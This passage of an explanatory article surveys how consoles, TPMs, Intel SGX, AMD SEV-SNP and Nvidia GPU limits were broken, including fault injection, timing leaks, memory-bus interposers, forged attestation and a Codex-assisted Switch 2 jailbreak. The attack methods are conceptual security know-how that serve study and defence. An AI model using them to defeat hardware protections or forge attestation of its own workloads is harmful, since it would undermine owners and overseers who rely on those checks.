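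Microsoft had prepared for such attacks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists random delays in the boot ROM, which make a fault hard to time, and memory protection, which limits the damage from a fault to a small area. Microsoft had also disabled the status signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's progress. In crtasm's discussion, Mike Hearn added that the boot ROM keeps a running fingerprint of its own steps, so it can detect if the processor skips one.

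Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate at about 1% for each fault. If the second fault works in 1% of the starts in which the first has already worked, the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

An attacker would need 10,000 starts on average. The chance of at least one success in *n* starts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 50% after about 6,900 starts and 95% after about 30,000. The average would have been 100 starts if a single fault had been enough, but Microsoft forced the attacker to defeat memory protection first.

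Those figures assume that the attacker already knows when to trigger each fault. Finding the right timing takes much longer, because even the right setting fails on most attempts and looks the same as a wrong one until it succeeds. If the right setting works once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker has to try a setting about 30,000 times to be 95% confident that it doesn't work. Ruling out 100 settings would take 3 million starts, and Gaasedelen's tuning ran into the millions.

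He had never glitched a device when he began in early 2024, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*. The constant restarts wore out several of his consoles' memory chips. By the time of the talk, the attack succeeded in one to 30 minutes. At 10,000 starts in half an hour, the console would restart five or six times a second, which is plausible because each attempt needs only the first moments of start-up.

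### One console at a time

Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. A commenter in crtasm's discussion who had seen the presentation said that the launch chips contained anti-glitching circuits that Microsoft had not finished debugging. The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had switched on its glitch detectors by the end of 2014, and that the later Xbox One S and One X split security work between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the check on the detectors too, but he has no plans to try.

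Other people can use Bliss without repeating Gaasedelen's two years of skilled work, but even on the 2013 model they have to modify each console individually. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that an owner has to solder a small programmable chip to the circuit board and remove some existing components. The faults also have to succeed again each time the console starts.

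The parts probably cost far less than Chen's $600, so the launch model seems to miss Microsoft's target if only materials are counted. The labour will still deter most people, and Pure Xbox (2026) did not expect ordinary owners to attempt it.

The Xbox One is usually said to have taken twelve years to break, counting from its release to the RE//verse talk. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History* records an earlier claim: on 12 May of an unstated year, Gaasedelen, under his nickname Doom, described running code in the boot ROM. Since he began work in early 2024, the year must have been 2024 or 2025, which would put the first public claim ten and a half or eleven and a half years after release. Microsoft had stopped making the console in 2020, before any of these dates.

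### Good engineering or little demand

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that the console lasted mainly because few people wanted to break it. Microsoft also released its own games for Windows, so pirates could copy the PC versions. A commenter in crtasm's discussion could name only a few exceptions, such as *Halo 5*.

From 2016, hobbyists could also pay to register for an official developer mode and run their own software, including emulators (programs that imitate older consoles). According to a commenter, a Microsoft developer had said in a talk that the company wanted to separate hobbyists from pirates so that the two groups would have no reason to work together. The fail0verflow group relied on a similar view of what motivates skilled hackers when it measured the time taken to break the PlayStation 3 from the day Sony closed the console to Linux.

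Developer mode can't explain the lack of known hacks in the first two years, when the console was new and its games were worth the most. It also didn't satisfy some hobbyists. Commenters complained that it restricted memory and did not work on consoles that Microsoft had banned from its online service. PC versions reduced the demand for copied games, but one commenter estimated that the Xbox One still had about 35% of the world market and thought that breaking any Microsoft product would earn a hacker a reputation.

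Gaasedelen's experience is better evidence of how strong the engineering was. If lack of interest had been the console's only protection, the first determined attacker should have broken it quickly. Gaasedelen had Chen's public explanation of the design, yet he worked for about two years and defeated only the earliest model. Lack of interest may still explain part of the decade before he started, though others may have tried during that time and given up without telling anyone.

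The PlayStation 4, which Sony released the same month as the Xbox One, sold about twice as many units, and Kotaku says that people considered it jailbroken by 2016. But *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) says that nobody had cracked either console for piracy in almost six years. Chen may have been counting only consoles with up-to-date software. Even if Kotaku's date is right, the comparison does not show whether the PlayStation 4 failed earlier because more people attacked it, because its protection was weaker, or both.

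### PlayStation 5: a race between updates

Sony released the PlayStation 5 in November 2020. Its hypervisor limits what a hacker can do after taking over the kernel. Over the following years, hackers published exploits that each worked only on particular firmware versions, and some people used them to run Linux.

On 29 September 2026 the developer Nathan Fargo published Relapse, a PlayStation 5 jailbreak that covered firmware 7.00 to 13.60. It combined a flaw in the console's web browser with one in the kernel (Antipov, *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, 2026). TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that most PlayStation 5s then in shops had vulnerable firmware and that the jailbreak took less than a minute. People were already using it to pirate *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had come out two weeks earlier.

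Relapse did not work on version 14.00, which Sony had released about two weeks earlier. Unlike Bliss, it relied on flaws that the manufacturer could fix. Only people who had not updated could use it, either because they had chosen not to or because their console had been sitting in a warehouse.

Sony can pressure owners who refuse updates, because new games often need new firmware. It required version 14.23 for the launch of *GTA 6* in November, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). Owners who wanted to play the game normally on launch day had to give up Relapse.

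Hackers kept looking for flaws in the newer versions. On 19 October a developer known as Gezine posted a video of a hidden settings menu on version 14.10, which was then 18 days old. Antipov reported that Gezine's method was unrelated to Relapse and had not been released. An earlier method of bypassing the hypervisor no longer worked on 14.10, so the video did not show that anyone could copy games or run any program they liked on that version.

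Sony released version 14.20 two days later, followed by 14.22 on 2 November, 14.23 on 18 November and 14.40 by 3 December. Its notes mentioned security fixes without identifying them. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, wrote in October that hackers were breaking new firmware almost as fast as Sony could release it. That is fair if a video counts as breaking the firmware, but owners of updated consoles could not use Gezine's method while it stayed private.

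A hacker called Jordy claimed to have a finished jailbreak for PS5 software version 14.23 and promised to release it if Sony had not fixed the flaw by 1 January. Kicevski (2026) reported in *PS5 Update 14.40 Adds Security Fixes as Jailbreak Status Stays Unclear* that Jordy had not checked whether version 14.40 fixed it. In September Sony had paid Jordy $50,000 for reporting a vulnerability. Such bounties give hackers a reason to report flaws to the manufacturer before making them public. Golberg (2026), in *Votre PS5 réclame encore une mise à jour ?*, attributed the quickening pace partly to AI tools.

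### Switch 2: two weeks with an AI assistant

Nintendo released the Switch 2 in June 2025, after modchips had used fault injection against later versions of the first Switch. A commenter in crtasm's discussion said that some of the new console's processors run in lockstep. In lockstep, two cores run the same instructions, and the chip can stop if their results differ. An attacker's fault would have to affect both cores in the same way to get past this check.

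The first public jailbreak avoided that problem by using software flaws. In October 2026, about 16 months after the console's release, Sammy Hajhamid published ns2jb for version 23.0.1, then the latest firmware. Owners could use it to run homebrew, modify games and back up saved games. It did not involve the boot ROM, and its effects ended when the console restarted.

In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes equipment that let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, operate the console without help. Codex could send button presses, see the screen, and restart the console after a crash using a gadget made for flicking light switches. Hajhamid first gave Codex the goal of running its own code on the Switch 2. Codex gained some control through the web browser, but not enough for a useful jailbreak.

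Hajhamid then suggested looking at games for the original Switch, which also run on the new console. Hackers had already broken the older console's root of trust, so he and Codex could decrypt and study its software. Codex found an exploitable bug in SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool sold as a game. Hajhamid also chose which part of the operating system to examine next.

TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) credited Codex with "the heavy lifting". In Hajhamid's own account, the person directing Codex had a larger role. He wrote that the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort, while Codex produced the demonstration, a modified *Mario Kart World*, in a day. His two weeks can't be compared directly with Gaasedelen's two years, because Gaasedelen attacked code that Microsoft could never change, whereas Hajhamid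 needed only flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

Few owners could use ns2jb for long. They needed a computer and a copy of SmileBASIC 4, which disappeared from Nintendo's online shop in the United States and Europe soon after the jailbreak became public. On 10 November, 19 days after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak, Nintendo released firmware 23.5.0. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) quoted OatmealDome, who follows Nintendo's updates, as saying the update fixed the flaw in the operating system. The flaw in SmileBASIC remained, but a program that exploited it could no longer get out of the game.

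## Chips that vouch for a computer's state: trusted platform modules and secure enclaves

Most PCs contain a trusted platform module, or TPM, which keeps a record of the software that has started. Other programs, or other computers, can use the record to decide whether to trust the PC. Unlike a games console, which starts only software that its maker has signed, a PC with a TPM lets its owner start any software.

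Intel and AMD also sell processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area where a program can run without the machine's operator reading its memory. An enclave can prove to a distant computer which program it is running. The proof is a statement signed with a key inside the chip, so anyone who extracts the key can produce the same proof for a program running without protection.

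### What a TPM records

A TPM stores keys and has a set of registers for measurements. When the PC starts, each stage of the start-up software computes a fingerprint of the next stage and sends it to the TPM before running that stage. The TPM combines this measurement with the register's current value:

new value = *H*(old value, measurement)

The register starts from a fixed value when the power comes on, and software can change it only by replacing its current value *v* with *H*(*v*, *m*), where *m* is a new measurement and *H* is the function that produces fingerprints. If the starting value is 0 and a PC starts bootloader A and then operating system B, the register ends up holding *H*(*H*(0, A), B). A tampered bootloader can send arbitrary measurements afterward, but it has no practical way to bring the register to the expected value.

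The TPM can "seal" a secret, which means it releases the secret only if the registers hold particular values. Windows uses sealing for BitLocker, its disk encryption. The TPM can also sign the register values for remote attestation.

Neither function stops owners from running the software they choose. If an owner starts Linux on a Windows PC, the registers hold different values and the TPM keeps the BitLocker key sealed, but Linux still runs. A TPM restrains its owner only when someone else withholds something unless the record matches what they expect. The online game *Valorant*, for example, has required a TPM on Windows 11 since 2021.

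Windows 11 shows how little having a TPM achieves without such a party. When Microsoft released the system in October 2021, it required the current version of the chip, TPM 2.0. But the installer that checks for the chip is ordinary software running on the owner's PC, so owners can bypass the check without breaking a TPM. Microsoft published a way to upgrade PCs that had only an older TPM, and free tools prepare installation drives that skip the check.

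### How attackers got secrets out of TPMs

Christopher Tarnovsky, the hacker NDS had hired to fight pay-TV piracy, announced in February 2010 that he had read secrets out of a TPM made by Infineon. He dissolved the chip's casing with acid and tapped its internal wiring with a fine needle. He took about six months to work out the attack, and anyone using it would need a laboratory and would have to repeat the procedure on every chip.

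Others left the chip intact and intercepted the data it sent to the processor. Many TPMs are separate chips, joined to the processor by wires on the circuit board. In BitLocker's usual setup the owner enters no PIN, so the TPM sends the disk key over those wires unencrypted every time the PC starts. The researcher Denis Andzakovic read the key this way in 2019, and in 2024 a hacker called stacksmashing used less than $10 of equipment to do it in 43 seconds on an older laptop. Huang had taken the first Xbox's key from exposed wires in 2002. On a PC, though, the attack usually benefits a thief, since the owner can already read the disk.

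In October 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw called ROCA, which needed no access to the chip. It affected RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a public number *N* into two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, Infineon's software built every prime in the form

*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. *M* was a fixed product of small primes, nearly as large as *p* itself, which left little room for *k* to vary. If *q* has the same form with *b* in place of *a*, the public number leaves the remainder 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ mod *M*. Anyone could therefore recognise a weak key from its public half. The researchers estimated that finding the private half of a common 2,048-bit key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing at most. An attacker had to pay that for each key,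 so the flaw exposed every affected device without making it cheap to attack them all. Infineon corrected the software, but owners also had to replace keys they had already generated.

TPM-Fail, published in November 2019 by Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar and two colleagues, recovered signing keys by timing the TPM. ECDSA, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3, needs a fresh random number for each signature. The TPMs signed slightly faster when that number began with zeros, so each fast signature revealed a few bits of it. With enough of these signatures, the researchers could calculate the key. The attack took 4 to 20 minutes on a PC with Intel's TPM, and it also worked on an STMicroelectronics TPM that had passed an independent security evaluation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites TPM-Fail as a reason not to make other security checks depend on a TPM.

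Newer PCs often have no separate TPM. A program on a small security processor inside the main chip does the same work, so there are no wires to tap. This firmware TPM is only as secure as that processor. In 2023 researchers in Berlin used voltage glitching to extract the secrets of AMD's firmware TPMs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) points out that similar techniques had already broken the security processor in AMD's server chips.

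### Intel SGX and its chain of keys

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, in processors released in 2015. SGX lets a program put part of its code and data in an enclave, and the processor prevents all other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing them. The processor also encrypts enclave data before sending it to main memory. An enclave can seal data for storage on disk by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret fixed in the chip.

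The security of an enclave depends on the processor itself, on a few enclaves that Intel has signed, and on microcode, the updatable instructions that control the processor's inner workings. Attestation links a program to Intel in several steps, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, and Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe:

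1. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and passes it to Intel's Quoting Enclave in a report that software cannot forge.
2. The Quoting Enclave signs a "quote" containing the fingerprint with the machine's attestation key.
3. In the version used on servers, another Intel enclave vouches for the attestation key with a Provisioning Certification Key, or PCK. The processor derives the PCK from a secret in its fuses.
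4. Intel has a copy of that secret, so it can work out the same PCK and issue a certificate for it.

A remote computer can trace these signatures back to Intel to check that a genuine Intel chip attests to the program, and can then send secrets to the program. If an attacker has the attestation key or the PCK, the signatures are still valid, but the program may be running on any computer.

### Five years of breaks, 2018 to 2023

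The Foreshadow attack, made public in August 2018, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early, as processors often do. The processor discards the results if the guess was wrong, but traces of the data can remain in its cache, a small fast memory. Foreshadow could read any enclave data in the cache, including Intel's attestation keys. Programmers could not protect their enclaves from it, because the operating system could move enclave data into the cache without running the enclave.

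Intel issued a fix, but in June 2020 researchers published SGAxe, which again extracted attestation keys, this time from machines that Intel's servers still rated as fully trusted. Another attack, Downfall, followed in August 2023 and leaked data from the wide registers that the processor uses for encryption and other tasks. By then Intel had stopped supporting its 2015 processors and issued no fix for them.

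Plundervolt, from December 2019, instead induced faults in the processor's calculations. Intel let software adjust the processor's voltage to save power, and an attacker could lower it just enough to corrupt an encryption inside the enclave. The attacker could then work out the key by comparing the wrong result with the right one. Intel blocked software from adjusting the voltage. In 2021 other researchers produced the same faults by attaching hardware to the voltage supply, which Intel does not count as an attack SGX should withstand.

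ÆPIC Leak, published on 9 August 2022, showed that when software read certain registers of the processor's interrupt controller, the processor returned leftover data from its caches, some of it from enclaves. The attacker did not need to interpret traces or cause faults.

Newer processors were not always safer, so a buyer who replaced an old processor to escape one flaw could end up with a different one. Foreshadow affected processors from 2015 to 2017 but not their successors. ÆPIC Leak affected only the two newest of the eight processor families that van Schaik and colleagues compared, and both were immune to Foreshadow.

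### Restoring trust after a break

Intel designed SGX to recover from security breaks. After a break, Intel releases microcode that fixes the flaw and raises the processor's security version number. The processor derives its keys partly from that number, so an updated machine can get a new attestation key that the old leak did not expose. Intel's servers then report machines with the old version as out of date.

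On the SGX machines of that period, the new version number had to be in place before the operating system started, so the update had to come in the BIOS, the start-up firmware supplied by the maker of the PC or its motherboard. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six SGX flaws. They calculated each manufacturer's median delay after a flaw became public, and the median across manufacturers was 52 days. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix and don't measure whether owners installed the fixes.

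Microsoft distributed the same six microcode fixes through Windows within 83 days of disclosure, two of them on the day itself. But a fix installed that way came too late in the start-up sequence to restore the machine's trusted status. Intel has since given operating systems on newer server platforms a way to raise the version number.

Intel also gave manufacturers time before it rejected unpatched machines. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak in December 2021, and the public learned of the flaw the following August. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (SGX.Fail), the website for van Schaik and colleagues' research, Intel planned to keep trusting unpatched machines until March 2023. For seven months, attackers would have had a published method for stealing keys from machines that Intel still vouched for. After hearing from the researchers, Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022,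 though the change was delayed until January for many popular servers and desktops.

### The Secret Network and PowerDVD

Anyone can inspect the transactions on most blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. The Secret Network, launched in 2020, kept transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. Every enclave held the same master secret, which could decrypt every transaction since the network began. A new computer received the secret automatically if it passed attestation.

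Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and registered it by following the network's instructions. They then extracted the master secret from the server's enclave. They decrypted only their own transactions to avoid exposing other users.

The network stopped accepting new computers on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem, and later replaced the master secret. Neither step could protect earlier transactions. Anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before the freeze, which took no expertise, could extract the secret from it years later. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the registered computers had been vulnerable. The leak threatened users' privacy but did not let anyone steal funds, because the network had kept control of users' money separate from SGX.

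PowerDVD, made by CyberLink, was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the keys for the discs' copy protection, AACS 2, inside an enclave. Its customers were ordinary film viewers who could not reasonably be expected to install a BIOS update before watching a disc, so CyberLink accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date.

Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an old laptop processor that was still vulnerable to Foreshadow. With that key, they could run CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and sign quotes as if it were running inside. CyberLink's server could not distinguish these quotes from genuine ones and sent the AACS 2 keys. The researchers then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX. Adam Batori, one of the researchers, demonstrated the break publicly in December 2023.

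CyberLink could have refused outdated machines, but that would have cut off paying customers. AACS's licensing body had faced the same choice when it delayed blacklisting software players in 2007. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended giving small groups of customers different keys, so that the company could trace a leak and revoke fewer customers' keys. Intel made CyberLink's position worse by leaving SGX out of its 11th- and 12th-generation PC processors, so the supply of PCs that could play the discs stopped growing.

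### More protected memory, weaker encryption

According to *SecScale* (2024), SGX on PCs could protect only 128 to 256 megabytes of memory because of how it guarded against tampering. The processor kept a tree of check values for the protected memory, with the top of the tree inside the chip. Whenever it read enclave data, it checked the values along one branch, so it could detect both altered data and old data that someone had put back (a replay attack).

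Each extra level of the tree protects eight times as much memory but needs another memory access. Going from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes, a 4,096-fold (8⁴) increase, takes four more levels. Intel decided this would slow servers too much, so its server version of SGX has no tree. Intel says this version can protect up to 1 terabyte.

Intel also changed the encryption. On PCs, SGX mixed in a value that changed with every write, but on servers it uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which varies only with the key and the memory address. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result.

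Somebody watching the memory can exploit this without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer who knows what it stored on two occasions can label the two encrypted values and read every later answer. In their paper, which Intel published in March 2021, Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the new method kept data confidential only from hardware attackers who saw the encrypted data once, and that it did not protect against physical tampering or replay.

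Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP use similar memory encryption. They protect a whole virtual machine rather than part of one program, so a cloud customer can move existing software into them without rewriting it.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Systems attacked |
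|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

WireTap uses an interposer to read data without altering it. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

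Battering RAM, an attack announced through KU Leuven, a Belgian university, uses an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same place. An attacker can then use one address to read or replace what an enclave stores at the other. Intel and AMD had responded to BadRAM, an earlier attack of this kind, by checking for duplicate addresses at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during the check and creates the duplicates afterwards.

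TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, say that hobbyists could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They contrast its cost with an earlier figure of around $170,000 from Lee, Jung and colleagues' *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Most of the saving came from using old, cheap logic analysers, which record electrical signals. Building the equipment still took expertise.

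Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's PCK by watching Intel's software compute a single signature. As in the PlayStation 3 attack, anyone who learns the random number *m* behind an ECDSA signature can calculate the private key. The software chose a new *m* for each signature, but processed it in small pieces and looked up each piece in a table in memory. Because the memory encryption was deterministic, the researchers could recognise which table entry the software had read and work out *m* piece by piece.

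The server had every current update and Intel's highest trust rating. Extracting its PCK took about 15 minutes. With that key, the researchers could sign quotes for TDX as well as SGX, because both rely on the same Intel enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that one forged quote passed at the highest rating even though its measurements were nonsensical.

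The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data on its AI chips. Nvidia's system needs an enclave on the host processor (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025), so a customer checks both a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a report from the graphics chip (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Chuang and colleagues forged the quote and presented a genuine report from a graphics chip in a different computer. They could then pass both checks while running AI workloads unprotected, and they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip.

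They also returned to the Secret Network, where they read one computer's private key from its memory traffic and used it to obtain the network's new master secret. The network had replaced the old secret after ÆPIC Leak but still gave the new one to every computer.

Every Intel server has its own PCK, so an attacker has to extract each one separately. But Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a verifier can't tell whether a quote came from a stolen key. If a service accepts any genuine Intel processor, as the Secret Network did, an attacker needs the key from only one. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but it may never find out if the thief is careful.

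### AMD's version-linked keys

AMD's early enclaves had one permanent signing key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign statements that the chip was running the newest version. For SEV-SNP, introduced with the EPYC Milan server processors in 2021, AMD tied the key to the firmware version.

Each chip has a random root seed in its fuses. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and the root seed serves as the seed for version 255. The chip calculates the seed for each lower version by applying a one-way function *H* to the one above:

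*s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄), and so on.

If the chip starts version 10, the unchangeable boot ROM calculates *s*₁₀, hands it over and blocks access to the root seed. Someone who takes control of version 10 can calculate *s*₉ and everything below it. To sign as version 11 they would have to run *H* backwards, which nobody can do in practice. AMD can therefore recover from a firmware flaw by raising the version number, even though the flawed firmware still runs on the chip. (The real design repeats the chain for several layers of firmware.)

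Researchers in Berlin defeated this with a physical attack in 2021. They disturbed the chip's voltage so that it accepted their own firmware as version 255, which gave them the root seed. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a way to get the seed from a Milan processor using only software. An operator can do this remotely by rewriting the server's firmware through its management system.

The attack starts from a mistake in Milan's boot ROM. AMD signed the encrypted form of some firmware, and the chip checked that signature without checking the decrypted result. An attacker who changed the decryption key could therefore change the program that ran, while the signature stayed valid. The key protecting this process was the same in every Milan chip. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 and raised the version number. Raising it worked as intended, because anyone exploiting the flaw could get only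 the seeds for the oldest firmware.

Shen and Qin then found that AMD had stopped firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from writing to them. Because a fuse can't go back to zero, an attacker can learn a hidden fuse's value by trying to set it to one. The chip's keys change if the fuse was zero and stay the same if it was already one. Shen and Qin also found a way to make the chip accept an attacker's signature in place of AMD's. Either method reveals the root seed, which lets an attacker produce valid statements for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

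AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD's fix for that flaw worked only while old firmware could not reach the root seed, and Shen and Qin had found a way for it to do so. AMD can't change the boot ROM or the seed in Milan processors it has already sold. Its next two generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack.

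Researchers found other attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. The Fabricked attack misdirects data inside the processor during start-up, and StackWarp exploits poor coordination between parts of a processor core. AMD responded by releasing updates that raise the version number. On a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked, a higher number no longer proves that the update is installed.

### Outside the threat model

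Intel and AMD declined to treat the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) referred to its 2021 paper, which had excluded such attacks, and did not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update.

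Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, defend this boundary. They argue that the interposer attacks confirm AMD was right to exclude physical attacks, because the interposer attacks require possession of a running machine. SEV-SNP protects a customer from a cloud company's software and from staff who control it remotely, but it relies on the same company to keep people with interposers out of the building. That reliance may be reasonable for a large cloud provider, which has a reputation to lose and thousands of customers to answer to.

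It is much less reasonable when the operator is a stranger. Chuang and colleagues observe that many blockchain services use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator, and that these services let anyone join from any location. Flashbots, which develops such services, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Proposals for verifying AI systems also use confidential virtual machines, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes.

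Better hardware can make some attacks harder. Some Intel server processors have an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each block of memory (Intel (2026)). An attacker who alters the data blindly has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, though it takes up space otherwise used to correct memory errors. The mode does not make the encryption vary from one write to the next, so an attacker who uses an interposer only to read memory traffic could still recognise repeated values. AMD's latest processors can hide encrypted memory from other software, but the TEE.fail attack reads it from the wires.

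### Checking where a machine is

Since nobody can fix the memory encryption in servers already in use, several groups have proposed checking who holds the machine. In *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, and a customer checks that the enclave is in the same machine as a certified TPM. Sakurai objects that this makes the enclave's security depend on a second device with flaws of its own. The check is also slow, since a physical TPM takes about half a second to produce a signed statement.

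An alliance called Proof of Cloud keeps a public register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to visit a site before adding a machine, and a majority of them must approve each entry. Intel has proposed a simpler system in which a server's owner signs a certificate containing the machine's identity number. AMD already offers cloud companies a signing key that shows which company runs a server.

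Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same as Intel's proposal but covers processors from several manufacturers. An organisation lists its machines by signing each processor's unique number. A customer runs the usual attestation, then checks that the processor's number is on the organisation's list. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

With such a list, an attacker can no longer impersonate a server using a key extracted from their own processor, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that processor, which is not on the list. The organisation can also take a compromised machine off the list without waiting for Intel or AMD.

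A customer cannot tell from the list whether a machine is still where the organisation put it, or whether anyone there has opened the case. Sakurai's design leaves physical security to the organisation and assumes that attackers cannot reach the machines. An organisation that wants to cheat can therefore attach an interposer to a server on its own list, and the customer's check will still succeed.

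## Limits on what a graphics chip may compute: Quadro features and the Lite Hash Rate limiter

Makers of graphics cards have tried to control what kind of work a card does, which is harder to identify than the program a console checks or an enclave proves it is running. Nvidia lets GeForce owners run any program, but it has reserved some functions for buyers of more expensive cards. In 2021 it also began slowing GeForce cards that were mining cryptocurrency.

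### Similar chips at different prices

Designing a graphics chip costs far more than making another copy of it, so manufacturers sell much the same silicon to several kinds of customer. Engineers and film studios will pay several times what a gamer pays, and for years Nvidia sold them cards under the name Quadro. If Nvidia's cheaper gaming cards, sold as GeForce, did everything a Quadro did, professionals would buy those instead, so Nvidia has to withhold something from them.

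A manufacturer can limit what a graphics card does by blowing fuses in the chip, which permanently disables some circuits. (Manufacturers also do this to sell chips with a defect in one area.) It can give the circuit board an identifier that other software uses to recognize the product. The card's firmware can set limits when the card starts. The driver, the program through which the operating system uses the card, can block a function.

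Owners have repeatedly bypassed the last three. In 2013 a hobbyist found that a few resistors on the GeForce GTX 690 set its identifier. Changing them made the driver identify the card as a professional model and enable multi-monitor and virtual-machine functions it had blocked. A decade earlier, a program called SoftQuadro had done much the same for GeForce cards by changing how the driver identified them.

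AMD relied partly on firmware to disable some of the processing units in the Radeon HD 6950, released in December 2010. Owners soon discovered that installing the firmware of the more expensive 6970 switched those units on. AMD disabled the units in the chip itself on later cards, so the method stopped working.

Nvidia's driver limited GeForce cards to encoding two videos at once, although the circuits could handle more. A free patch to the driver removed the limit. Nvidia itself later raised the limit in steps, to eight by 2024.

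Nvidia also blocked the GeForce driver from working inside a virtual machine. Whoever runs a virtual machine controls what the software inside it can detect, so users hid the signs that the driver checked for. Nvidia dropped that restriction in 2021 but still did not allow a GeForce card to be shared among several virtual machines. Hobbyists enabled sharing on older GeForce cards by giving Nvidia's software a false identifier. This failed on the next generation because sharing required a hardware feature that GeForce cards did not offer.

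### Slowing down one kind of calculation

Until September 2022, Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, paid people called miners to run calculations that secured its network. Miners used graphics cards to guess numbers in search of one that met a certain condition, and on average they earned in proportion to the number of guesses they made. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (megahashes per second, or MH/s).

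Each guess involved 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a table of several gigabytes. That is about 8 kilobytes per guess, so a card running at 60 MH/s read about 490 gigabytes a second, close to the most its memory could supply. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, pointed out that this constant, almost entirely random reading made mining fairly easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing work.

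Gamers were already struggling to find cards. TechPowerUp reported an estimate that miners and scalpers (who buy scarce goods to resell) got about 700,000 current cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of the supply. In February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs).

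Nvidia said it wanted GeForce cards to reach gamers. Smith described a commercial motive as well. When miners sold off their cards after the 2018 crash, those cards competed with new ones. Mining cards with no display output would avoid this because gamers could not use them.

Many people assumed that a driver limit would not last. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman's reply that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing it.

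### From Nvidia's own driver to a full bypass

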